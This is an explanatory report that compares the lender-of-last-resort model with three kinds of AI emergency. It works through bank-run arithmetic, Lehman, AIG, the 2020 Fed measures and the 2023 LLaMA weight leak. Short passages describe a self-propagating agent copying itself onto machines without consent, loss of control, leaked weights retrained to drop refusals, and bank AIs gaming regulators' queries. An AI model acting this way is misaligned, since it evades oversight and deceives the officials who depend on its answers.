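# Limits of the lender-of-last-resort analogy for AI emergencies

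## How a lender of last resort stops a bank run

A lender of last resort is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends to sound institutions in a panic when nobody else will. The idea developed in nineteenth-century London, where one bank failure tended to lead to another, and central banks now treat the role as one of their basic duties. It is the best-known example of a backstop, a measure that a public authority holds in reserve for when private measures fail. This makes it an obvious model for what a government should hold ready in case an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes badly wrong. How far the model applies to AI depends on why lending stops a bank run, which a small example shows.

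### Why a sound bank can fail

Banks use short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, traces their fragility to this mismatch, because a bank cannot sell its loans quickly at a high price, while its depositors can withdraw at any time. A bank is liquid if it has enough cash, or assets that sell quickly at full value, to pay what is due now. It is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and a solvent bank can still be illiquid.

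A hypothetical bank has loans of 100 and deposits of 90, so its equity, the owners' stake, is 10. Every loan will be repaid in full if the bank can wait, but a buyer who has to decide today will pay only 80 cents on the dollar. Depositors ask for 30. The bank has no spare cash, so it sells loans with a face value of 37.5 to raise the money. It is left with loans of 62.5 and deposits of 60. Its equity has shrunk to 2.5, but it survives.

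If depositors ask for 50 instead, the bank has to sell 62.5 of loans. That leaves 37.5 of loans against 40 of deposits, so the bank is insolvent even though no borrower has missed a payment. Each dollar withdrawn reduces equity by 25 cents, so withdrawals of more than 40 make the bank insolvent. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw more than that has good reason to join them, no matter how good he thinks the loans are. If everyone withdraws, selling all the loans raises 80, so the first 80 of deposits are paid in full and the last 10 are not paid at all.

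Suppose a central bank lends the bank the 50 and takes loans as collateral, which it keeps if the bank does not repay. The bank can then pay its depositors without selling anything. It still holds loans of 100, and it owes 40 to depositors and 50 to the central bank. Its equity is still 10, less the interest, so the remaining depositors have no reason to run.

The outcome changes if some borrowers will never repay and the loans are truly worth only 85. The bank was then insolvent by 5 before the run began. The central bank's loan of 50 still lets the early depositors withdraw in full, but the bank still owes 90 in total and has 85 to pay it with. The central bank recovers its 50 from the collateral, leaving 35 for the remaining depositors, who are owed 40 and so lose 12.5 cents on the dollar. If the authorities had closed the bank on the first day and shared out the 85, every depositor would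 have lost between five and six cents on the dollar. The loan does spare the bank the cost of a quick sale, but it cannot cover the shortfall of 5 and shifts that loss onto the depositors who were slow to leave.

| | Loans held, at true worth | Owed to depositors | Owed to central bank | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 withdrawn, bank sells loans | 62.5 | 60 | 0 | 2.5 |
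| 50 withdrawn, bank sells loans | 37.5 | 40 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 50 withdrawn, central bank lends 50 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Same central bank loan, but true worth is 85 | 85 | 40 | 50 | −5 |

### Two outcomes for the same bank

The standard theory of such runs comes from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In their three-date model, one unit of money invested at the start returns *R*, which is more than 1, if the bank leaves it invested until the end, but only 1 if the bank pulls it out halfway. Some depositors will discover halfway that they need their money at once, while the others can wait, and only the depositor ever knows which kind he is. The bank in effect insures depositors against needing money early by promising *r*, also more than 1, to anyone who withdraws halfway. It serves them in order of arrival until it has nothing left. If a fraction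 *f* of deposits leaves halfway, each depositor who waits receives *R*(1 − *rf*)/(1 − *f*), or nothing if the withdrawals have emptied the bank.

For example, suppose *R* is 1.5, *r* is 1.2, and a quarter of depositors need their money early. If only that quarter withdraws, each of the others gets 1.5 × 0.7/0.75 = 1.4 by waiting, which beats 1.2, so they wait. If everybody withdraws, the bank owes 1.2 for each 1 it can raise, so it runs out of money before everyone is paid, and anyone who waited gets nothing. Each depositor is then better off joining the queue. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no depositor can do better by changing only their own choice. With these numbers, withdrawing becomes the better choice when a depositor expects more than half of all deposits to be withdrawn.

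A bank can tip from calm into a run for reasons unrelated to its loans. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, and even sunspots. In an older account, which they credit to the economist Irving Fisher, depositors run because the bank's assets have lost value. The two kinds of run look the same from outside. In the model, a run does real damage even when the bank is healthy, because the bank has to raise cash by calling in loans and ending investments that would have been profitable.

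A bank can also stop a run without borrowing, by announcing that it will stop paying out once a set share of deposits has been withdrawn. In the numerical example, any cut-off between a quarter and a half removes the reason to run, because enough is certain to remain for those who wait. This works perfectly only when the bank knows how many people will need their money in a normal month. Otherwise, a freeze leaves some depositors without cash they need. Deposit insurance avoids that problem because the state can raise taxes to honour its promise. In the simplest version of the model, the promise costs nothing as long as depositors believe it.

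Diamond and Dybvig discuss the lender of last resort only in their conclusion and do not model it. They argue that a central bank's lending can do the same job as deposit insurance when the bank's assets carry no risk, but is less credible when they are risky. Always lending would encourage banks to take more risk, while lending selectively leaves depositors unsure about the central bank as well as their own bank, and that uncertainty alone can start a run. Their example is the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve had the power to lend but made little use of it.

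### The rules of Thornton and Bagehot

Bankers and journalists had worked out most of the practical advice long before anyone wrote down a model. In *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit* (1802), Henry Thornton described how the failure of one English country bank set off a general run on its neighbours unless someone stopped it early with a large supply of gold, which only the Bank of England had. Without help, he wrote, prudent and ultimately solvent people had to stop payment along with the reckless.

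Thornton also saw that a lender could think itself generous and still do too little. Suppose that alarm in the country draws three million pounds of gold out of the Bank of England, and the Bank meanwhile reduces its banknotes in circulation by one million. Its loans to merchants will have grown from four million to six, and its directors will expect thanks. But London now has a million pounds less in notes for its daily payments, so the pressure gets worse. Money was what had run short, so Thornton thought the Bank should watch the quantity in circulation, to which the amount it had lent was a poor guide.

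He did not want the Bank to relieve everyone. *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort* (Goodhart, 1999) quotes his view that help should not be so quick and generous that careless bankers escaped the natural consequences of their conduct, or so slow and meager that the general interest suffered.

The more famous text is Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), which drew on the panic of 1866. Overend Gurney, one of the largest bill brokers in the City of London, failed on 10 May that year, and according to the Bank of England's *The demise of Overend Gurney*, the debates that followed shaped ideas about the Bank's role as lender of last resort. Some of the Bank's directors believed it could stay out of a panic and let others fail. Bagehot thought this was a delusion. English trade ran on borrowed money, so if the Bank stopped lending, the people who already owed it money could not repay it,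 and other banks would withdraw their deposits from it. The Bank had already tried both policies in the panic of 1825. It first hoarded its reserve, and credit almost ceased. It then lent in every way it could think of, and the panic passed.

From this he drew two rules. Loans in a panic should carry a very high rate of interest, to deter people who wanted to borrow only as a precaution and to protect the reserve. At that rate, the Bank should lend as much as the public asked for on all good banking securities. "Good" meant whatever lenders accepted in ordinary times, since panic had made even sound securities unsaleable. He wanted the Bank to lend this broadly because news that it had turned away someone with good security would cross the market within half an hour and add to the alarm. Refusing bad security would not do this harm, because unsound borrowers were few and kept quiet for fear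 of discovery.

Part of Bagehot's complaint was that nobody knew in advance what the Bank would accept. The Bank may have acted better than it communicated. In *The Bank of England as lender of last resort*, Anson, Bholat and colleagues (2017) went through its daily ledgers and found that its behaviour in the mid-nineteenth century broadly conformed to the rule now named after him.

Later versions of that rule differ from the book's. Danielsson (2026), in *Bailouts*, gives the conventional summary, which is to lend freely, at a penal rate, against good securities. Madigan (2009) quotes a fuller version by Paul Tucker of the Bank of England, in which central banks lend early and without limit "to solvent firms". *Lender of Last Resort* (1989), published in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's *Economic Review*, goes further and includes among the classical rules that insolvent institutions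 should fail and that the lender should announce its terms before any crisis.

Goodhart looked for these additions in the originals and found no "penalty" rate in either author. Bagehot wanted a rate above the one that prevailed before the panic, which is a milder demand than a rate above the market's during it. In his day, 6 or 7 per cent counted as very high. He also did not ask the Bank to examine the borrower's solvency, and he defined the "sound" people he wanted to protect as those with good security to offer. His Bank could not literally lend "without limit", since it could run out of money. He admitted that his policy might not save it, but thought that nothing else would. Le Maux (2021), in *Bagehot for Central Bankers*, warns that the adage is vague or even misleading to readers who do not know the British banking system it came from.

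The gap between the book and the summary matters in the worked example. A central bank that lends on collateral alone would have made the loan of 50 whether the true worth was 100 or 85, but one that lends only to solvent firms would first have to know which figure was right.

### Whether anyone can tell in time

Goodhart argues that a central bank usually cannot know whether a bank asking for help is solvent. Banks that run short of cash go first to the money market, where other banks will lend to them against good collateral. A bank turns to the central bank when its good collateral is running out and nobody will lend it enough unsecured. By then there is already some doubt about its solvency, or it would not need to ask. The central bank has hours to settle that doubt. In a crisis, the prices it would use swing widely or disappear, and complicated derivatives positions are hard to value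 at any time. Panic can also make a viable firm temporarily insolvent, so the bank's solvency can change while the central bank is assessing it. In the worked example, all anyone sees on the day is an offer of 80 cents on the dollar, which is consistent with the assets being worth either 100 or 85.

He returned to the point in *Balancing lender of last resort assistance with avoidance of moral hazard* (2017), arguing that a borrower who is certain to repay can always find a lender, so a liquidity problem almost always means that lenders doubt the borrower's solvency, rightly or wrongly. Danielsson agrees that illiquidity and insolvency can be impossible to tell apart in real time, and adds that the authorities often prefer to err on the side of caution.

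The best-known clean case began on 20 November 1985, when a computer malfunctioned at the Bank of New York, a leading dealer in US government bonds. The bank's system kept paying for the bonds it bought but rejected the cash due for the bonds it sold, and the shortfall grew rapidly. Nobody doubted that the bank was solvent, and other banks held the missing cash as surpluses. But no single bank could lend so much, and arranging a syndicate would have taken too long, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the money overnight. Goodhart treats this as an exception that tends to support his rule.

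Several economists reply that central banks should stop lending to individual banks and instead supply cash to the whole market by buying securities, letting sound banks bid for it. The central bank then doesn't have to judge any particular borrower. Goodhart answers that news of a large bank's failure causes fear, which makes it much harder to judge how much cash the market needs. The 1985 case also seems to me to support him, since the cash existed but did not reach the bank that lacked it.

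Tucker, by contrast, defends the solvency test in *Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks*. He would rule out a loan if the central bank has recognised, or ought to have recognised, that the firm is "fundamentally bust or broken". The two positions are closer than they sound, because Goodhart accepts that a central bank can and should refuse some requests, and Tucker's test does not require certainty. They differ over unclear cases, where the lender has to guess whether the firm is solvent. Relying on collateral, as Bagehot did, protects the lender if that guess is wrong, but it does not protect the depositors who stay behind in a bank worth 85. This difficulty was central to the rescues of 2008.

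### Four conditions for lending to end an emergency

Lending works in the example because several conditions hold together, and it stops working if any of them fails. The list below is this report's own way of comparing emergencies, not a rule of central banking.

1. A shortage of cash is what spreads the harm. In the example the bank loses equity only because it has to sell in a hurry, and other depositors run only because they expect it to. Cash ends both. The original fault can lie elsewhere, as it did at the Bank of New York in 1985. The overnight loan did not repair the computer, but the fault was reaching other firms in the form of missing payments, and money could replace those.

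2. The borrower's assets cover the loan. They have to cover it on top of everything else the borrower owes, or the lender gets its money back and the emergency carries on, as it does when the loans are worth 85. Where the cover is in doubt, somebody must be ready to take a loss. Goodhart concludes that in a large crisis this will be the government, which has the power to tax, and that the government will therefore decide how to handle the crisis.

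3. The lender can identify the borrower and bind it to terms. A central bank lends to a named bank, under a contract, at a stated rate, and holds the collateral. It can also refuse. By convention central banks lend only to domestic commercial banks, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) only to member governments, in part, Goodhart notes, because this keeps down the work of monitoring.

4. The lender can supply what is missing faster than the harm grows. In 1866 the Bank of England had a reserve of about £5.8 million just before Overend Gurney fell. By Bagehot's account it lent £13 million over the next few days, its reserve went down to nothing, and the government had to help. A modern central bank does not face that limit in its own currency, because, as Danielsson puts it, it creates the very balances that the banks are short of. Tucker (2009), in *The repertoire of official sector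 interventions in the financial system*, derives everything about central banking from this power.

Even within finance, the power to create money has a limit. A country whose banks owe dollars cannot create dollars, and if it prints its own currency to buy them, the exchange rate falls and undoes most of the benefit. The IMF can lend foreign currency, but it cannot issue money freely, and Goodhart doubts that its many member governments could agree quickly on who should bear a loss. Speed matters more now than when he wrote. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California announced that it had sold securities at a loss and would raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, by Danielsson's figures.

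### Three kinds of AI emergency

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which developers produce by training the model on data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Compute is the chips, servers and electricity used to train and run models. A company that trains the most capable models of its time is a frontier developer. Most of its customers never hold the weights, but send requests over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents, and get answers back.

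The first kind of emergency is a leaked model. An employee may copy the weights, an intruder may steal them, or someone who received them under an agreement may pass them on. The new holder can run the model on their own machines without further contact with the developer. They can also train it further, for instance to answer requests that the developer had trained it to refuse. Anyone who obtains the file can make more copies that work as well as the original.

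A self-propagating agent is a different problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using software tools and accounts. For example, it might search a company's files, write a program, run it and correct the errors. An agent skilled enough at breaking into computers could copy itself, or start other agents, on machines without their owners' consent. Each copy needs compute and can look for another machine to spread to. Loss of control is when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system of this kind.

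The last kind happens without a theft or break-in, when a developer or software supplier releases a faulty version of a widely used system, often as a routine update. It goes wrong for all users at about the same time. Some faults are obvious, such as computers crashing and failing to restart, but others are hard to notice. If a chatbot starts giving worse advice in the same confident tone, days can pass before anyone connects the complaints.

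## Lehman Brothers, AIG and the 2020 pandemic: what central bank money could not fix

Central bank lending has limits even in finance, where the lender-of-last-resort model comes from. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, made no loan to save Lehman Brothers, and two days later it lent $85 billion to AIG. The panic continued after both decisions. When the pandemic disrupted bond markets in March 2020, the Fed stabilized them within weeks, but the pandemic continued.

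### Lehman's last weekend and the loan to AIG

Lehman Brothers was a New York investment bank with about $600 billion in assets. It had few ordinary depositors and borrowed much of its money through repos, in effect very short loans of cash against securities. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball 2016) puts these loans at more than $200 billion in early 2008. Investment banks expected lenders to keep renewing repos because the lenders held securities worth more than the cash they had lent, but Bear Stearns, a smaller rival, lost its repo funding in March 2008. The Fed lent almost $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take Bear Stearns over. It also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which let investment banks borrow from it directly, as commercial banks already could.

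Lehman's own run came in the week of 8 September. By Friday the 12th it had almost no cash. That evening the heads of the largest banks met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, told them that Lehman would get no public money. *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter, 2010), written by the New York Fed's general counsel, gives the New York Fed's side of what followed. Bank of America dropped out on Saturday and bought Merrill Lynch instead. By Sunday the other banks had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's least saleable assets so that Barclays, a British bank, could buy the firm. But Lehman's trading partners would stay only if somebody guaranteed its trades until the sale closed. Barclays needed a shareholder vote to do that, and the British authorities refused to waive it. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1.45 on Monday morning. The Fed kept only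 its New York brokerage running, with loans of $20 billion to $28 billion, until Barclays bought most of it later that week.

The next firm in trouble was American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities and had to hand over cash as those securities lost value. On Tuesday evening the Federal Reserve (2008) announced a two-year loan of up to $85 billion, at 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other. AIG pledged all its assets and gave the government 79.9 per cent of its shares. The stated terms were close to Bagehot's advice to lend against good security at a very high rate.

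### Did the Fed have the power to save Lehman?

The Fed normally lends only to banks that take deposits. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let it lend to other firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances", if they could not get enough credit elsewhere. The loan also had to be "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank" that made it. No one has defined "satisfaction" precisely. The Fed's most senior lawyer told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, "You have to be pretty confident you will be ..." Ball points out that in 2008 the section did not require the borrower to be solvent.

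Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, has maintained since October 2008 that Lehman could not meet this test. He told Congress in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers* (Bernanke 2010) that the Fed's only tool was short-term lending against adequate collateral. He argued that Lehman needed substantial new capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts to open on Monday, and that no agency had the authority to provide either. Baxter says the same about the guarantee, and adds that a loan to the parent company would have gone straight to creditors who were pulling out their money. He considers AIG different because it owned sound insurance businesses whose shares fully covered the loan.

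Ball checked this against Lehman's accounts. At the end of August the firm reported assets of about $600 billion and debts of $572 billion, leaving equity of $28 billion. Other financial firms thought it had overvalued its property and private-equity holdings by $15 billion to $30 billion. By their estimates, its equity was between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion.

Ball then works out the worst run Lehman could have faced, in which it can sell nothing and every creditor leaves except the holders of $115 billion in long-term unsecured debt. Lehman owes about $570 billion in total, so it needs $455 billion in cash, and it has about $570 billion of assets to pledge. Ball's more realistic estimate is that $88 billion would have kept the firm going for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility already accepted.

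The records of that weekend also count against the official account. Ball found much discussion of Lehman's liquidity but no sign that anyone had checked whether its collateral was adequate or been held back by the law. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the authorities had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to protect themselves. He later regretted this. According to City AM's *Bernanke*, a newspaper account of his 2010 testimony, he had kept quiet about Lehman's weakness for fear of alarming the markets further. But when the inquiry asked him for the collateral shortfall in dollars, he gave no figure. The Fed had refused to let Lehman's London brokerage use the facility, but a week later it gave that access to the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

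Ball thinks the real reasons were political. Paulson had already taken criticism for earlier rescues and did not want to be "Mr. Bailout". He and the Fed also underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do.

*The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a post on the Money and Banking blog, disputes Ball's conclusion, mainly on the grounds that Lehman's solvency was doubtful. Barclays was the only buyer to come forward in months of searching, and the economists Cline and Gagnon estimate that the firm's net worth was minus $100 billion or lower. Lending to an insolvent firm harms its remaining creditors and makes every later borrower look insolvent, which deters sound banks from borrowing.

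Ball has the better case on collateral. He gives figures, and the officials who had access to Lehman's books never gave any that contradicted him. But his worst case also shows that a loan that was safe for the Fed might have solved little. After the run he assumes, Lehman would have owed the Fed $455 billion and its bondholders $115 billion, against assets of $570 billion. If those assets had then lost a tenth of their value, the Fed would still have got all its money back, because it would have been repaid first, but the bondholders would have got only about half of theirs. Bernanke was probably wrong that the law ruled out a loan, but Lehman probably did need capital as well, as he said.

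A loan could still have been worth making. Lehman's managers had begun planning a six-month wind-down but dropped it when they learned that the Fed would not finance it. Ball argues that a loan could have given even a doomed firm time to sell its businesses with less disruption. Money and Banking doubts that this would have changed much for the financial system, because by one measure US financial firms were already more than $900 billion short of capital at the end of July.

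The AIG loan is hard to reconcile with the Fed's position. AIG's main collateral was untraded shares in insurance companies, which Ball thinks may have been worth less than the loan. On 8 October the Federal Reserve (2008) announced that it would provide up to $37.8 billion more in cash in exchange for securities from AIG's insurance subsidiaries. Total public support eventually passed $184 billion. AIG lost more than $100 billion over six quarters before it returned to profit in 2009, and the government eventually made a profit too. But the government could easily have lost money, and a lender that has to more than double its commitment to keep a borrower from failing is doing more than covering a temporary shortage of cash.

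### Why guarantees and public capital followed

Judge (2019), in *Guarantor of Last Resort*, explains why lending was not enough. A loan against collateral can stop a run by creditors who are leaving only because they expect others to. If they doubt the bank itself, the loan can speed up the run, because the central bank's claim on the best assets leaves less for anyone who stays. Creditors would need to know that their bank was solvent and had enough collateral of the right kind, but people hold short-term debt largely because they don't want to investigate either.

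A guarantee avoids this problem because the creditor no longer has to know anything about the bank, only that the government will pay. It works whatever the reason for the run, provided people believe the government can afford it.

The US authorities turned to guarantees within days of Lehman's failure. A money market fund, which investors treat much like a bank account, had lost money on Lehman's debt and could no longer pay back a full dollar per share. Investors withdrew more than $170 billion from such funds within a week. The Treasury guaranteed the funds that signed up, and the Fed lent banks the full price of assets they bought from money market funds. The banks did not have to repay if the assets went bad, so Judge counts these loans as guarantees in effect. The loans exceeded $150 billion within ten days. In October the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures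 US bank deposits, extended its cover to more than $800 billion of further deposits and, at the peak, $345.8 billion of new bank debt.

Some of these promises cost very little. No fund failed under the Treasury's guarantee, and it collected more than $800 million in fees. The FDIC lost money guaranteeing deposits but earned more than that by guaranteeing bank debt. Such promises can cost far more when the banks are insolvent, as Ireland's were. The Irish government guaranteed about €440 billion of bank debts and deposits at the end of September 2008, more than twice the country's annual output, and by November 2010 it needed a rescue from the European Union and the IMF.

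Guarantees stop creditors from leaving, but they do not make a bank solvent. The bank in the earlier example, with assets really worth 85 and debts of 90, is still short by 5 after any loan. If the government instead buys new shares for 15, the bank has assets of 100 and equity of 10. The government may never get that money back, so the purchase is public spending, and it needed a vote in Congress. The House of Representatives rejected the plan, then passed it in early October after share prices had collapsed. On 14 October the Treasury offered to buy up to $250 billion of bank shares. Judge concludes that markets began to work without support only after the authorities had dealt with both the shortage of capital and the lack of information about where the losses were.

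Judge proposes giving the Treasury Secretary a standing power to issue emergency guarantees, all of which would expire two years after the power was first used. The guarantees would stop the run, and the deadline would force officials and Congress to find the losses and decide who bears them. The weakness is that the Secretary would still have to decide at the height of a panic, with poor information, which debts to cover. Judge accepts this, but argues that central banks already make the same choice while presenting it as ordinary lending.

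### How the Dodd-Frank Act narrowed the Fed's powers

The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, Bernanke told the Fed's policy committee that the best protection was a structure, in place before a crisis, that set out when and on what terms the government would intervene. American Banker's *Fed officials found crisis tools lacking 2008 record shows* quotes the remark from the transcript.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 supplied part of that structure, mostly by restricting the Fed. The Fed may now use section 13(3) only for programmes open to a broad class of borrowers, and a rule it adopted in 2015 sets the minimum at five eligible firms. The Fed can no longer design a loan to rescue one company, as it did for AIG. The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance, the collateral must protect taxpayers from losses, and insolvent firms cannot borrow. The FDIC needs the consent of Congress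 to guarantee bank debt on the scale of 2008. The Act also created a separate procedure for large failing firms, in which the FDIC takes control and winds the firm down at the expense of its shareholders and creditors.

This settles the argument over Lehman for future cases, but a practical difficulty remains. The law now requires the Fed to decide whether a borrower is solvent, and Goodhart's objection was that a central bank can seldom tell in time. The law professors Hal Scott and Eric Posner, both of whom Judge discusses, think Congress was wrong to limit the Fed's power and should have expanded it. Judge prefers to leave decisions that may cost public money to elected officials.

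### March 2020: markets recovered and the virus spread

The next large test began outside finance. As the coronavirus spread and governments closed shops, offices and borders, companies and investors around the world wanted cash. They even sold US Treasury bonds, which investors usually buy when frightened. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, which rises when their price falls, went from about 0.5 per cent on 9 March to about 1.2 per cent on 18 March, as share prices also fell. Investors again pulled money out of money market funds, and many companies could not borrow at interest rates they could afford.

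In 2020, the Fed worked within the Dodd-Frank limits because whole markets were short of cash and it did not need to single out individual firms. It bought securities under its ordinary powers and used section 13(3) for broad lending programmes.

| Market under strain | Fed measure in 2020 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds and mortgage securities | Purchases announced 15 March, with no upper limit from 23 March | At least $700 billion in the first announcement |
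| Dollar borrowing outside the US | Dollars lent to 14 foreign central banks, on terms widened on 15 and 19 March | About $450 billion at the peak in late May |
| Money market funds | Loans to banks that bought the funds' assets, announced 18 March | Just over $50 billion at the peak in April |
| Corporate bonds | Promise to buy, announced 23 March | $750 billion offered, about $14 billion bought |

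The Fed's total assets grew from about $4.2 trillion in late February to about $7.2 trillion in June. The last row of the table stands out because corporate bond prices began to recover on the day of the announcement, weeks before the Fed bought any. Boeing, which had asked for government help in March, raised $25 billion from private investors at the end of April. As in Diamond and Dybvig's model, most of the effect came from a promise that people believed. Taxpayers' money also backed that promise, as Congress set aside $454 billion on 27 March to absorb losses on the Fed's programmes in case companies did not repay their loans during the pandemic.

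The Federal Reserve's measures did not act on the virus. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, acknowledged on 3 March 2020 that a cut in interest rates would not reduce the rate of infection or fix a broken supply chain. A restaurant whose customers were staying at home had lost its income, and a loan would leave it with the same loss and a new debt. US unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent in April, when the bond markets were already recovering. Households and small firms needed money that they would not have to repay, and Congress provided it in a relief act worth about $2.2 trillion. Slowing the infection took distancing, tests and eventually vaccines. US regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, and by the end of the year more than 350,000 people in the United States had died with the disease.

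In both 2008 and 2020, the Fed's lending gave others time to fix problems it could not fix itself. That time was very valuable in 2020 because others used it. Companies replaced lost income with long-term borrowing and did not have to sell assets at panic prices. The relief act took effect before a financial collapse could add to the job losses. Vaccine developers needed nine months, and a banking crisis would have made their work harder. Baxter notes that the Fed's lending after the fall of Bear Stearns also gave Lehman six months. Lehman raised about $6 billion in capital in June but found no buyer, and by September it was short of capital, cash and confidence.

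### When AI makes the run faster

Some AI emergencies would resemble the bond market of March 2020 more than the virus. Suppose that many companies let AI agents manage their cash, with instructions to move it out of any bank that looks unsafe. In the numerical version of Diamond and Dybvig's model, a depositor should withdraw once he expects more than half of all deposits to be withdrawn. A human treasurer might need a day of phone calls to reach that view, while software could reach it in seconds. Agents built on the same AI model and reading the same news could well reach it together. As in any other run, the bank would lose its deposits because depositors expected others to withdraw, so cash from the central bank would help.

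Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, apply this argument to the whole financial system. They treat AI as an agent that maximises profit on most days and survival on the rare day when bankruptcy threatens. After a shock, it can stay or run. If the shock looks mild, the best choice is to hold on or even buy at the low price, and a fast AI steadies the market. If the shock looks dangerous, the first to sell gets the best price, so the AI sells, calls in loans and withdraws funding as quickly as it can. They therefore expect calmer markets on ordinary days but worse crises, which might take minutes or hours rather than days or weeks. An AI might sell everything before its owner could answer a call from the head of the central bank. Firms that buy their models and data from the same few suppliers would also tend to run at the same moment.

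This forecast is based on theory. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that no notable crisis of this kind has happened yet, and they draw comparisons with older trading programs, including those behind the record one-day fall in share prices on 19 October 1987. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, repeats the estimate of minutes or hours without new measurements. Still, it is plausible that crises could get faster, since depositors needed only a day to bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

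Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that switching the AI off, the obvious alternative to lending, would work in most cases. Firms that depend on an AI system may be unable to function without it, and the shutdown could disrupt the market. Exchanges do halt trading when prices fall too fast, but a halt does not help a company that needs its deposit to pay wages that afternoon.

A lender that had to act in minutes would need to make most of its decisions beforehand. In 2008 the authorities had a weekend to discuss Lehman, and even that was too short. Danielsson and Uthemann propose facilities that start automatically when a published condition is met, such as a fall in prices of a certain size. If the central bank is committed to buying at that point, trading AIs have nothing to gain from coordinating on a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. The facility might then never be used. A badly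 designed one would give firms a reason to push prices to the trigger and collect the money.

The collateral would also have to be in place. Judge describes a proposal by Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, for a "pawnbroker of last resort" that lends against assets banks have deposited with it in advance. If the bank in the earlier example has deposited its loans of 100 and the central bank has agreed to lend 60 against them, the bank can pay out 60 at once, well above the 40 at which forced sales would have ruined it. The lender also needs legal authority to act without waiting for a meeting. A bank can already borrow from the Fed against collateral it has deposited, but a new programme for other firms needs the Treasury Secretary's approval. The payment system also has to be open when the run happens.

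Officials would also want to know what the private systems were about to do. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest direct links through which a central bank's AI could ask the banks' AIs how they would respond to a shock or to a rescue. They expect banks to game the answers, for example by predicting disaster unless help arrives, but think the authorities could catch some of this by asking several banks the same question in different ways.

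A faster crisis leaves even less time to settle the question that divided Ball and Bernanke. An automatic facility would lend the same 60 even if the bank's loans were really worth only 85. The central bank would get its money back, but only 25 would be left to cover the last 30 of deposits, a loss of about 17 cents on the dollar. To avoid that, supervisors would have to value the loans before the run and keep the valuation up to date, or the government would have to agree in advance to cover the loss.

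## The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and why copied weights cannot be recalled

A central bank can replace the money that depositors withdraw during a bank run, but a leak of AI model weights leaves nothing to replace. The developer still has its own copy, and the problem is that other people now have copies too. In March 2023, this happened with LLaMA, a model made by Facebook's owner, Meta. Cox, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

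### How the weights became public

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through the companies' own services. Meta instead let approved researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry download the weights, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

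On 3 March a link to download the weights through BitTorrent appeared on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent needs no central store because everyone who downloads a file can also pass pieces of it to others, so the file stays available as long as enough of them stay online. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Cox that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would keep its open research practices.

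Meta then began sending takedown notices. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to remove copies that users had uploaded, and the site complied. Two weeks later it sent a notice to GitHub, which hosts software projects. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) named llama-dl, a project with a script for downloading the weights from another site. Other users had already copied the project, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 versions. The project's author, who uses the name shawwn, told a reporter that he had downloaded the weights from Facebook, not 4chan. If he was right, removing the torrent on the first day would not have contained the leak.

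Takedown notices work on companies that can be located and have a reason to obey the law, though even then the removal can be temporary. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, a user can dispute a claim, and GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the claimant sues. Meta had no comparable way to reach the people who had the file on their own computers.

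In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had tried to prevent a leak and what it had done since to track the copies. They thought Meta should have expected the weights to spread. The senators wrote that developers can respond to abuse by updating a model that runs on their own servers, but LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors".

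### What people built with LLaMA

The original LLaMA was awkward to use because Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation, but outsiders fixed that within weeks. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduces an internal memo by a Google researcher who had kept a dated list of the outsiders' work.

| Date in 2023 | Development listed in the memo | Stated cost or equipment |
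|---|---|---|
| 12 March | A programmer runs LLaMA, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi | A hobbyist's miniature computer |
| 13 March | Stanford University releases Alpaca, a LLaMA that follows instructions, and another developer shows how to repeat the training cheaply | Hours on one consumer graphics card |
| 18 March | LLaMA runs at a practical speed on a MacBook | A laptop |
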